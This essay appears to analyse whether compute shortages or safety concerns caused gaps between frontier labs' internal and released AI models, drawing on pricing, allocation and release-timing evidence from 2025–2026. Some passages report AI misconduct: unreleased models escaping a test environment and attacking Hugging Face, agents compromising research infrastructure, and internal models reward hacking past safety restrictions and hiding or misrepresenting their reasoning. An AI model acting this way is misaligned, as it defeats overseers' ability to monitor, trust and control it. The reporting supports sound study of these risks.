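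A lab short of compute might cap usage rather than raise prices partly because shortages come and go during the day. A price high enough to eliminate the queue on a weekday afternoon would leave servers idle at night. The lab could change its prices every hour, but companies that run agents want to know what a job will cost before they start it. A cap that applies only at busy times is simpler, and the lab can drop it as soon as new chips arrive.

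Caps also let a lab raise its prices without appearing to. According to Epoch AI, the big providers have mostly left their subscription prices unchanged and added more expensive tiers, such as OpenAI's $200-a-month plan alongside its $20 one. If a lab halves what the $20 plan includes, its heaviest users pay twice as much per token, while light users notice nothing. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the interviewer mentions developers who see usage limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of a shortage. Blocking these tools makes sense if subscribers use them to run agents around the clock for a flat fee.

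The highest bidder for a lab's strongest model may also be the wrong customer. If Alder sells its large model at $50 per million tokens, a rival can buy 100 billion tokens of training examples for $5 million. Even at $125, they would cost $12.5 million, far less than developing a leading model. A well-funded group of hackers might pay more than the hospital it intends to attack. High prices keep out ordinary customers long before they keep out rivals and hackers, so a lab worried about these buyers has to choose its customers individually.

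Competition limits how far labs can raise prices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article about the prospectus, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Parekh expects OpenAI to target this margin and undercut it. Anthropic did lower its prices, which cost it $600 million in the third quarter, slightly more than its operating loss of $567 million. Nolan notes, however, that the loss also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic probably cut prices because it thought it would otherwise lose too much business, since doing so just to keep the queue long would be odd.

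### Do chips really move between uses?

The allocation model assumes that a lab can move its chips to whatever is most valuable. The best public evidence for this comes from August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the week when Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their chips, the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

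If a 17.2% rise elsewhere replaced 85% of what Astra lost, the other classes must have started with nearly three times as many chips as Astra. Astra's share therefore fell from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total shrank by only about 2%. OpenAI says its researchers also described finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra.

All of this happened within research and did not involve customers. OpenAI's figures cover reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and related experiments. A week is also a short period, and some of the change might have happened anyway.

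Events a few weeks earlier would better test whether chips move from research to customers. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that all this training depended on, then restored it with strict limits. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the limits, so other research of the same kind couldn't use the freed chips. Some of the chips may have gone to serving customers, but they may equally have gone to other research or sat idle, and OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these.

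Some people familiar with the labs doubt that chips move this way. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing power, described a constant competition inside labs between research and deployment, and wondered whether the labs run experiments at night, when fewer people are using ChatGPT. An anonymous reader objected that research teams get compute budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips almost fully busy. The comment isn't strong evidence, but it is believable, since a training run that loses its chips every afternoon is hard to plan.

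The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they describe different periods. A fixed budget prevents a research team from handing over its chips on a day when customer demand is high. Executives can still give research a smaller share next quarter, so customers and research compete for chips when budgets are set. Moving chips from customers to research should be easier, because an experiment can start whenever customers leave a rack idle.

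A lab can move much of its hardware between serving customers and training. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip among those it rents from Amazon, Google and others. But some chips suit certain jobs better than others, and OpenAI has begun designing chips specifically for inference. The more inference chips a lab owns, the less it gains by moving capacity from customers to training.

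### How Anthropic divides its compute

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies, using press reports of Anthropic's own projections for 2025. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's compute at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference took about 40% of the total. The Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai spent far less, and inference took a smaller share, about 22% at Minimax and 5% at Z.ai. Anthropic's $6.8 billion total fits well with its later filing. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves a plausible $2.4 billion for the last three.

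Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. These figures can't both be compute alone, because they add up to $12.1 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the total for all uses at $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes salaries and other research costs. If the $2.4 billion is all compute, serving took about 27% of the $8.945 billion, and research and everything else took the remaining $6.5 billion.

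Serving's share therefore seems to have fallen from 40% to 27% while demand was growing rapidly and Anthropic was cutting quotas. The categories may not match exactly, since Anthropic might, for instance, count the cost of free users differently from Epoch AI. But the fall is large, and it suggests that customers were short of tokens partly because research was getting most of the new chips.

This is more surprising given how profitable serving had become. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $6.80 for every dollar spent on serving customers, up from about $1.20 a year earlier. The ratio Anthropic advertises to investors, roughly two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, is lower because it also counts research compute. If Anthropic could have sold more tokens on the same terms, leaving the chips in research meant that it valued the research at more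 than $6.80 per dollar spent.

That is probably an overestimate, because $6.80 is an average and the next customer may be worth much less. Flat-fee subscribers who hit their quota are the extreme case, since they pay nothing extra for more use. A lab can therefore have many subscribers who want more use but few profitable sales to turn down. Anthropic may also have been unable to move chips quickly enough in a half-year when its revenue grew much faster than it had planned.

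### What pushes a lab to sell

Research brings in no money while it is under way, but a lab still has to pay for the compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of September 2027. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than those commitments, and Anthropic also has to pay salaries. It has enough cash to get through a bad year, but it could not keep giving research a growing share of its chips if sales stopped growing. The company writes in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

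Investors could cover the difference for a while if they believe a lab's internal models will eventually be worth more than its products. Patel expects labs to eventually stop releasing their best models. They would then need either very patient investors or older models that keep selling well.

Older models sell well only until a rival offers a better deal. Suppose a competitor releases a model as good as Alder's small one and charges $10 per million tokens. Alder has to match the price, and a rack serving the small model now earns $4 a second, the same as one serving the large model at $50 per million tokens. Until then, Alder had no commercial reason to sell the large model. If the competitor cuts its price again, Alder will lose money by holding the large model back, unless it can use the racks for research. Anthropic's difficulties after Astra appeared show how quickly customers can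 move.

A lab with a comfortable lead faces less pressure from competitors to release its best model, so compute scarcity should produce the widest model gap at whichever lab is furthest ahead. The pressure also eases if every leading lab is short of chips at the same time. Each can then keep its largest model for its own staff and sell a distilled one without losing customers, until one lab releases its large model anyway or gets enough new chips to serve it cheaply.

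## In which cases has a shortage of compute held a model back?

Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have limited access to several of their strongest models for different reasons. A shortage of compute clearly limited access to GPT-4.5 in 2025, but had almost nothing to do with the delay to GPT-5.6 in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest case to judge, because Anthropic was both short of chips and worried about hackers.

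### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in stages, starting on 27 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, and paying developers got the model that day. Plus and Team subscribers would get it a week later, and companies and universities a week after that. Altman explained the delay in a post that Quartz quoted: "we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", the chips that run the models.

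GPT-4.5's price supports this explanation. The Decoder lists it at $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. A request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer cost 75 cents on GPT-4.5 and 3 cents on GPT-4o. At developer prices, a Plus subscriber would have used up the $20 monthly fee in about 27 GPT-4.5 requests of that size. According to HiDubai Focus' *OpenAI to Roll Out GPT-4.5 to ChatGPT Plus Users in Phases*, Altman spread the Plus launch over several days because launching to everyone at once would have meant "a very low rate limit".

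On the day it launched GPT-4.5, OpenAI warned that it might not keep offering such a large model to developers, because it had to balance serving current models against building future ones. It later told them that access would end on 14 July 2025. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as cheaper, faster and better on several benchmarks, according to a notice that a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*. The developer disagreed and offered to pay more to keep GPT-4.5. So OpenAI was turning away at least some willing customers, though perhaps too few to justify keeping chips for them.

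A shortage of compute explains nearly all of OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-4.5, but the public did not miss much. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, wrote that the model's capabilities already lagged those of competitors. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 36.7% on competition maths problems, while o3-mini, a cheaper model trained to reason before answering, scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5 scored below o3-mini on one coding benchmark and above it on another.

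Any developer willing to pay could use GPT-4.5 from the first day, even though OpenAI was out of chips. A lab can therefore sell its largest model during a shortage, so scarcity alone may not explain why a lab doesn't sell a model at all.

### Altman's better models

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman told reporters at a dinner that the company had better models, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, Fortune). This is probably the most direct statement by the head of a lab that a compute shortage was causing a gap between its internal and public models.

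The claim is believable for a product as large as ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users. If one of the better models cost as much per request as GPT-4.5, one request per user per week would come to $525 million a week at the price for developers, or about $27 billion a year. Even if serving the model cost half its price, OpenAI would have needed nearly $14 billion of compute a year, close to the $16 billion it reportedly spent on all compute in 2025. The real models may have been cheaper or more expensive, but a lab could easily have a model it can't afford to give to everyone.

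Altman did not name the models or say how much better they were, or whether they were ready to release. At the same dinner, he predicted that OpenAI would spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres, and a shortage of capacity is a good argument for that spending. He was also apologising for the way OpenAI had launched GPT-5, and it may have helped to mention that the company had something better. The statement may still be true, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

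A shortage of compute probably kept these models out of ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions, but it is unclear whether that is also why nobody could buy them. OpenAI had sold GPT-4.5 to developers when it was out of chips, so it could presumably have sold these models too, at a high enough price.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Mythos by accident on 26 March 2026, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft announcement of the model. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as the first of a new tier of models that were larger, more capable and more expensive than its Opus models.

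Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was very expensive to serve and would be very expensive for customers to use. The Information also quotes the company as planning to make it "much more efficient before any general release", a condition unrelated to concerns about hackers.

The draft also gave misuse as a reason. Anthropic expected models like Mythos to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them, so it planned to give defenders access first. According to The Decoder, it would then gradually expand access for developers. So in March, Anthropic was prepared to give the public both reasons. When Fortune asked about the draft, a spokesperson mentioned only the model's capabilities, saying that because of them Anthropic was "being deliberate about how we release it". By the 7 April system card, the main stated reason was the model's hacking ability.

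The change of emphasis is suspicious, because a company looks better holding back a dangerous model than admitting that it doesn't have enough servers. But Anthropic had been testing the model's hacking abilities, and the results may simply have made cost seem unimportant by comparison. Anthropic also wrote the draft for customers, not as a private admission, and may have called the model very expensive partly to prepare them for the price.

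Much other evidence points to a shortage. The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable because server capacity was not keeping up with demand, after Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in two months. Anthropic also cut customers' quotas at busy times that spring. The Financial Times reported that a wider release of Mythos would have to wait until Anthropic could serve it reliably. A popular model that used several times as much compute per token would have made the shortage worse.

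Anthropic's choice of customers fits the misuse explanation better than a shortage of compute. From April, about 150 organisations received the preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for people who defend software and networks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts the price of the model's successors at about half the preview's, which implies that the preview was priced at around $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written. A drug company that wanted Mythos for chemistry could not buy it, even if it would have paid as much as a security firm. A lab that only lacked chips could have offered the model to every business at that price or a higher one, with a cap on use.

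Limiting the model to a small group of partners made sense for safety, and it also kept total usage predictable. The company therefore gave up less by restricting access than a lab with idle chips would have, which may have made the restriction easier to agree on.

### Why the release of Fable 5 does not settle the question

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, fifteen weeks after its staff received an early version of Mythos Preview and nine weeks after it announced the restriction. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The classifiers, which pass most risky requests to Opus 4.8, are a plausible solution to the problem Anthropic had described. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that at least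 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data ran entirely on Fable 5, so the safeguards left most customers with the stronger model.

Anthropic's compute situation had also changed by then. It had rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and it was charging $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5, about half the price of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's profit margin stayed the same, the cost of serving a token also fell by about half, which sounds like the efficiency gain it had wanted before a general release. But Anthropic may also have accepted a lower margin. The two models aren't exactly the same either, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either one.

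An outsider can't tell from the dates whether safeguards or a shortage of compute delayed the release. Suppose that a general release required both safeguards and capacity, and that Anthropic released the model on 9 June, as soon as it had both. If the capacity was ready on 15 May and the safeguards on 9 June, getting chips sooner would not have brought the release forward. If the safeguards were ready on 15 May and the capacity on 9 June, the shortage caused the last three and a half weeks of delay.

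Knowing whether the chips or the safeguards were ready last would help, but it wouldn't settle which one delayed the release, because the two schedules influence each other. A company that expects its safeguards to take until June has little reason to pay extra for chips in April. If it can't get chips until June, it has less reason to hurry the safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release something in June, since it had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before.

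Amodei later gave a simpler account. On 21 October, he replied on X to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI and listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was waiting until June to release models that Anthropic had had since February. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

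The claim is probably partly true, but it overstates the cost of caution if Anthropic could not have served the model earlier. If capacity was ready in mid-May, safety concerns delayed the release by less than a month, no matter how long Anthropic had already had the model. Before then, Anthropic could have sold small amounts at a high price, which would have shown customers how far ahead it was but earned far less than four months of normal sales. Amodei was also defending the company's safety record at the time, so he had little reason to mention the server shortage.

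According to *Behold Mythos!*, some subscription plans included Fable 5 at launch, but customers might have to buy extra usage credits after 23 June. That looks like rationing, and suggests that Anthropic still lacked the capacity to give subscribers as much use of the model as they wanted. Before that date, though, the US government issued an export control order, and Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide within days of the launch, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported. The dispute was still unresolved in late June, so demand in those weeks is weak evidence of how scarce the model would otherwise have been.

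Compute scarcity would probably have prevented Anthropic from launching Mythos in April at an ordinary price with generous limits. It does not explain why Anthropic refused to sell the model to most businesses at any price. Fear of misuse, the reason the company gave, explains that better. Compute was a substantial second cause, and for some of the nine weeks between the April announcement and the June release, it may have been enough by itself to prevent a mass-market launch.

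### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June, about two weeks after the order to Anthropic, and limited access to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did this at the US government's request and had told the government who the partners were. The model came in three sizes, from most to least capable: Sol, Terra and Luna.

OpenAI's explanation is more believable because the company was unhappy with the government's process. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI sent the White House a list of proposed customers and got feedback, but could not explain how officials made their decisions. OpenAI objected publicly that such a process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. President Trump had signed an executive order that month calling for a voluntary process for sharing new models with the government,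 but OpenAI's executives said that this process did not exist yet.

The public got access to GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the review, and that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. OpenAI also sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The delay was partly about safety, because officials were worried about the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity. But the government asked for it after OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards.

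The prices make a shortage of compute an unlikely cause. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists Sol at $30 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. Terra cost $15 and Luna $6. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. If Terra was also cheaper to run, a lab short of chips would have wanted to move customers to it from GPT-5.5 quickly. OpenAI instead restricted all three models, which kept customers on older models that were probably more expensive to run.

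Even Sol may have saved compute. OpenAI says it is 54% more token-efficient on coding tasks for agents. If that means 54% more work per token, a job that used to take a million tokens would take about 650,000. Cheaper tasks might lead customers to run more of them, so total compute use could still rise, but that would be a reason to plan for more demand and hardly a reason to hold back Luna.

Compute scarcity is therefore a very weak explanation for this delay. OpenAI was ready to sell the models, and their prices suggest that it could serve them. The delay also lasted only about two weeks.

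### GPT-6 Astra

Safety problems delayed OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, by several weeks. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, other unreleased OpenAI models had escaped a restricted test environment over the summer and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face made it public, and Astra was held up while OpenAI rebuilt its safety tools.

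OpenAI's August restrictions on its own staff's work with Astra support this explanation. A shortage of chips for serving customers wouldn't require a company to move its research into more secure environments. OpenAI also had chips that could run Astra but used them for other models.

OpenAI began the phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help. It scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reserved these abilities for a small group of trusted defenders, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

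This model was released in nearly the reverse order of GPT-4.5, which went first to the subscribers who paid most in February 2025, as one would expect when capacity is short. In September 2026, this model went first to organisations using OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity platform, and Pro subscribers complained that they had to wait. Altman apologised and said he hoped, but could not promise, that people would have access over the weekend. By Monday 7 September, Free Press Journal reported that all paying customers could use the model.

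Safety might explain why defenders went first, but it doesn't obviously explain why everyone else waited only a few days, since defenders can't repair much software over a weekend. A company might also launch in stages to check that its servers can handle the load, even if it has plenty of chips. OpenAI had said on the first day that other paying customers would get access within days, so the short wait was at least partly planned.

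Astra cost more per token than Sol, but its price doesn't suggest that it was too expensive to sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. OpenAI says it trained Astra to use fewer tokens and make fewer failed attempts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, in which Astra cost about the same as Sol to run on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher, with both models at their highest effort settings.

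Scarcity did appear after Astra's release, when demand was so high that OpenAI reportedly considered closing new sign-ups for its Pro plan. This would have rationed a model that people could already buy. Existing subscribers would have kept Astra, and developers could still have paid for it by the token.

Safety work therefore explains most of the delay before September, and compute scarcity mattered more afterwards. The shortage might have lengthened that delay slightly if OpenAI used the time to prepare more servers, but there is little evidence of this. Astra's abilities affected when it came out and who got it first more than its serving costs did.

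### The unreleased models of autumn 2026

By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had even stronger models with no release date. In Mills's reporting for Axios, more than two dozen sources described the main obstacle as control, not computing capacity.

Two of the problems arise from how the models learn. During reinforcement learning, stronger models have become better at earning rewards by cheating, including by evading safety restrictions. Researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning they wrote before acting, but according to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. A classifier that detects requests about hacking would do little about either problem, because the user's request might be harmless.

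The labs have strong commercial reasons to release these models if they can. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Customers would presumably pay a lot for research assistants like these. Many employees told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety. They were criticising their employers, so they seem unlikely to have invented a flattering excuse for a shortage of servers.

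Their account could still be incomplete, because people who work on safety know more about dangerous behaviour than about what it costs to serve a model. If a model is obviously too expensive to sell, employees may also never get as far as arguing about whether it is safe to release. The lab would use it internally or distil it into something cheaper. Reports about release disputes will therefore tend to miss models that were held back only because of their cost.

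The companies' replies also fit the safety explanation. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Unlike delaying a sale, delaying training also deprives the company's own researchers of a better model, so a lab that only wanted to save its chips for research would not usually do it.

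No public figures show that these models are too expensive for customers. The labs could charge well above $50 per million tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and sell only as much as their compute allowed. A shortage of compute probably limits how widely the labs could sell these models, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they don't sell them at all.

### What would distinguish the causes

Some of the most useful evidence is public, but it has to be compared across cases. Prices in the table are per million output tokens, and the last column is a judgement.

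| Case | First customers | Price | What came before wider access | Weight of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Pro subscribers and paying developers | $150 | A staggered launch with limited chips | Very high, but developers had access at once |
| OpenAI's unnamed models, August 2025 | None known | Unknown | Unknown | High for mass release, if Altman was right |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5, April to June 2026 | About 150 organisations | About $100, then $50 | Safeguards, more compute and a lower price | Substantial, but less than misuse |
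| GPT-5.6 Sol, June to July 2026 | Partners named to the government | $30 | A federal review | Almost none |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Organisations using a security platform | $50 | New safety tools | Low before release, high afterwards |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | None known | None | Not yet released | Probably low |

A model's price can help show whether a compute shortage held it back, because labs lose money if they serve an expensive model cheaply for long. If a lab launched a model at a high price and cut the price as it obtained more chips, that would suggest capacity had been the constraint. GPT-5.6 doesn't fit this pattern, since it had an ordinary price from the start. But a high price may also reflect a lack of competition, and a lab can subsidise a model to win customers.

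Usage caps after release are a better test of capacity. If a lab holds back a model for safety reasons and then releases it without tight limits, it probably had enough chips, or got them in the meantime. Tight limits are harder to interpret, because they show that the lab cannot meet demand at its chosen price, but the lab might have released the model with the same limits months earlier if it had considered the model safe. Caps on Astra would therefore be weak evidence about why it was late.

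The choice of early customers also helps indicate whether a shortage of compute held a model back, as the contrast between GPT-4.5 and Astra shows. A lab short of chips should favour customers who pay more per token or use less compute. It has no special reason to prefer customers who defend hospitals to those who sell insurance. Vetting customers suggests a concern about misuse, although a lab that planned to restrict a model anyway might consider both compute and misuse when choosing them.

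It would also be easier to tell why a model was delayed if a lab's capacity changed while its safeguards stayed the same, or the reverse. If a lab opened a large data centre and released a model the next week with the same classifiers it had used for months, a shortage of compute would be the likely cause of the delay. If it had spare capacity but released the model only after a new classifier passed its tests, the delay was more likely due to safety. Mythos Preview is hard to judge because capacity and safeguards both changed within a few weeks. A longer record of releases might separate the two causes, since new data centres and new safeguards will not always arrive together.

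The export control order to Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market for reasons unrelated to chips, which made it an unusually good test of how much scarce capacity the model had been using. The racks that had been serving Fable 5 became available for other work. If Anthropic loosened its limits on Opus in the following days, Fable 5 had probably been using a lot of that capacity. If the limits stayed the same, either Fable 5 had been using little or the chips had gone to research. Anthropic could answer this from its own records, and developers who tracked their usage limits that month might be able to answer part of it.

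For models that are still unreleased, the first outside sale may give the best evidence of why they were held back. Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the labs and give outsiders access only through particular products for businesses, science and mathematics. The limits on each customer might reveal the lab's reason. The existence of the products alone would not, because they would limit both dangerous uses and total demand for compute. If a vetted mathematics institute could buy as much as it wanted but could use the model only for mathematics, the lab would probably be worried about controlling how the model is used. A tight monthly allowance for the same institute would suggest that a shortage of chips was still part of the reason.

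## How far ahead are internal models, and how well can outside evaluators tell?

Labs rarely publish test results for models they haven't announced, so outsiders have to estimate the gap by guessing how many months ahead the labs are and then working out how much AI improves in that time. *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

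The most widely used measure of a model's capability is its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50%. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours.

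Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If internal models follow the same trend, a lab that is L months ahead has a model with a horizon of

27 × 2^(L/3.6) hours.

A three-month lead gives about 48 hours and a six-month lead about 86.

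### How much the estimate can bear

The ratios in this estimate are more reliable than the hours. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The 27 hours could then be as little as 12 or as much as 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a 10% error in the doubling time, a model three months ahead would have between 1.7 and 1.9 times the public horizon, instead of 1.8.

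It is also unclear whether going from 27 hours to 48 is a big improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so early models could multiply their horizons with only small gains in ability. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples seem to be roughly equal steps in difficulty. If so, going from 27 hours to 48 is about as hard as going from 5 hours to 9. However, METR warned that its older tasks, which were available for this kind of analysis, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

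A bigger problem is that the horizon mostly measures work with checkable answers. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and labs can therefore train models by trial and error. A lab could have an internal model with a 48-hour horizon that is hardly better than its public model at choosing what to research.

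The estimate therefore illustrates what an assumed lead of a few months would mean on one scale. Nobody has measured the internal models it describes.

### Do the known dates fit?

For a few models, the dates of internal use and release are known well enough to check the guess.

| Model | In use inside the lab | General availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
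| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 20 July 2026 | 7 September 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

The Mythos figure may overstate the lag in ability, because Fable 5 was a successor to the model that staff received in February. But Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within days under the export control order, so the public soon fell behind again. Astra's starting date is also approximate, because OpenAI reports Astra-class training experiments from 20 July, many of them safety tests, and staff may have begun using the model for ordinary work before or after that date.

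Models improve in steps, so the gap between internal and public models on a particular day can be very different from the average. On 2 September, OpenAI's best model on general sale, GPT-5.6 Sol, was far weaker than Astra at hacking. Most of the gap should have closed when Astra came out, apart from the hacking abilities that OpenAI reserved for defenders.

The gap soon returned. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved the problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the company describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The run lasted 88 hours, so OpenAI must have been using the model by about 4 September, the day after the first outside organisations got Astra. Unless OpenAI has since sold the model under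 another name, the gap had reached three months by early December.

A lag of three to six months therefore seems reasonable, though it may be slightly long for models that a lab is eager to sell. The estimate excludes models that a lab never releases, because they have no lag to measure.

### What a bigger budget adds

The inference-budget gap is easier to put in dollars. Parekh uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 monthly plan, used to its limit, provides about $2,500 of tokens at developer prices. OpenAI's median researcher, at over $600 a day, would use about $12,600 in a month of 21 working days, or five times the plan's limit. A researcher at the 90th percentile, at over $7,000 a day, would use about $147,000, or 59 times the limit.

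Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs, but OpenAI valued the usage at its list prices, so it probably spent less. The gap has opened quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly, and until June the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than the people did.

Five times as much inference doesn't necessarily produce five times as much work, because extra agents are of limited use to a researcher who has no time to check their output. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of the tokens.

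The Navier–Stokes run shows what a lab can do when people are less of a bottleneck. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours. This is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that the company put the compute cost in the millions of dollars. If it was $3 million, a subscriber who used a $200 plan to its limit every month would need a century to consume that much.

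*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that labs use AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary people. That is about right for the Navier–Stokes run. At a cost of $3 million, the run used roughly $820,000 of compute a day, while a fully used $200 plan provides about $83 a day. For OpenAI's median researcher, Wildeford's figure is more than a thousand times too high.

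Governments and large companies also shouldn't be compared with subscribers, because they can pay by the token. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At $40 per million, the current price of the best public models, those tokens would cost about $1,250. Many small businesses could afford that, but they could not buy access to the unreleased model used in the run, so in this case the model gap mattered much more than the budget.

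It's hard to tell how much of the Navier–Stokes proof came from a better model and how much from a larger budget. A wealthy outsider could perhaps have paid for 10,000 agents running Astra, if OpenAI had the capacity and allowed it, but nobody has published results from Astra on the same problem with the same budget. The proof is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's model and budget could do together, but weaker evidence of how much better the model was. People also dispute how much of the idea was OpenAI's. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that drafts they had put into the company's coding tool may have influenced the work.

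### Why the same lag can matter more later

As long as horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month lead means a horizon about 1.8 times as long. From 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, the same lead meant a horizon only about 1.4 times as long. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the factor would be 3.2. Faster progress therefore leaves a lab's customers further behind its internal models, even if the lab releases every model as promptly as before.

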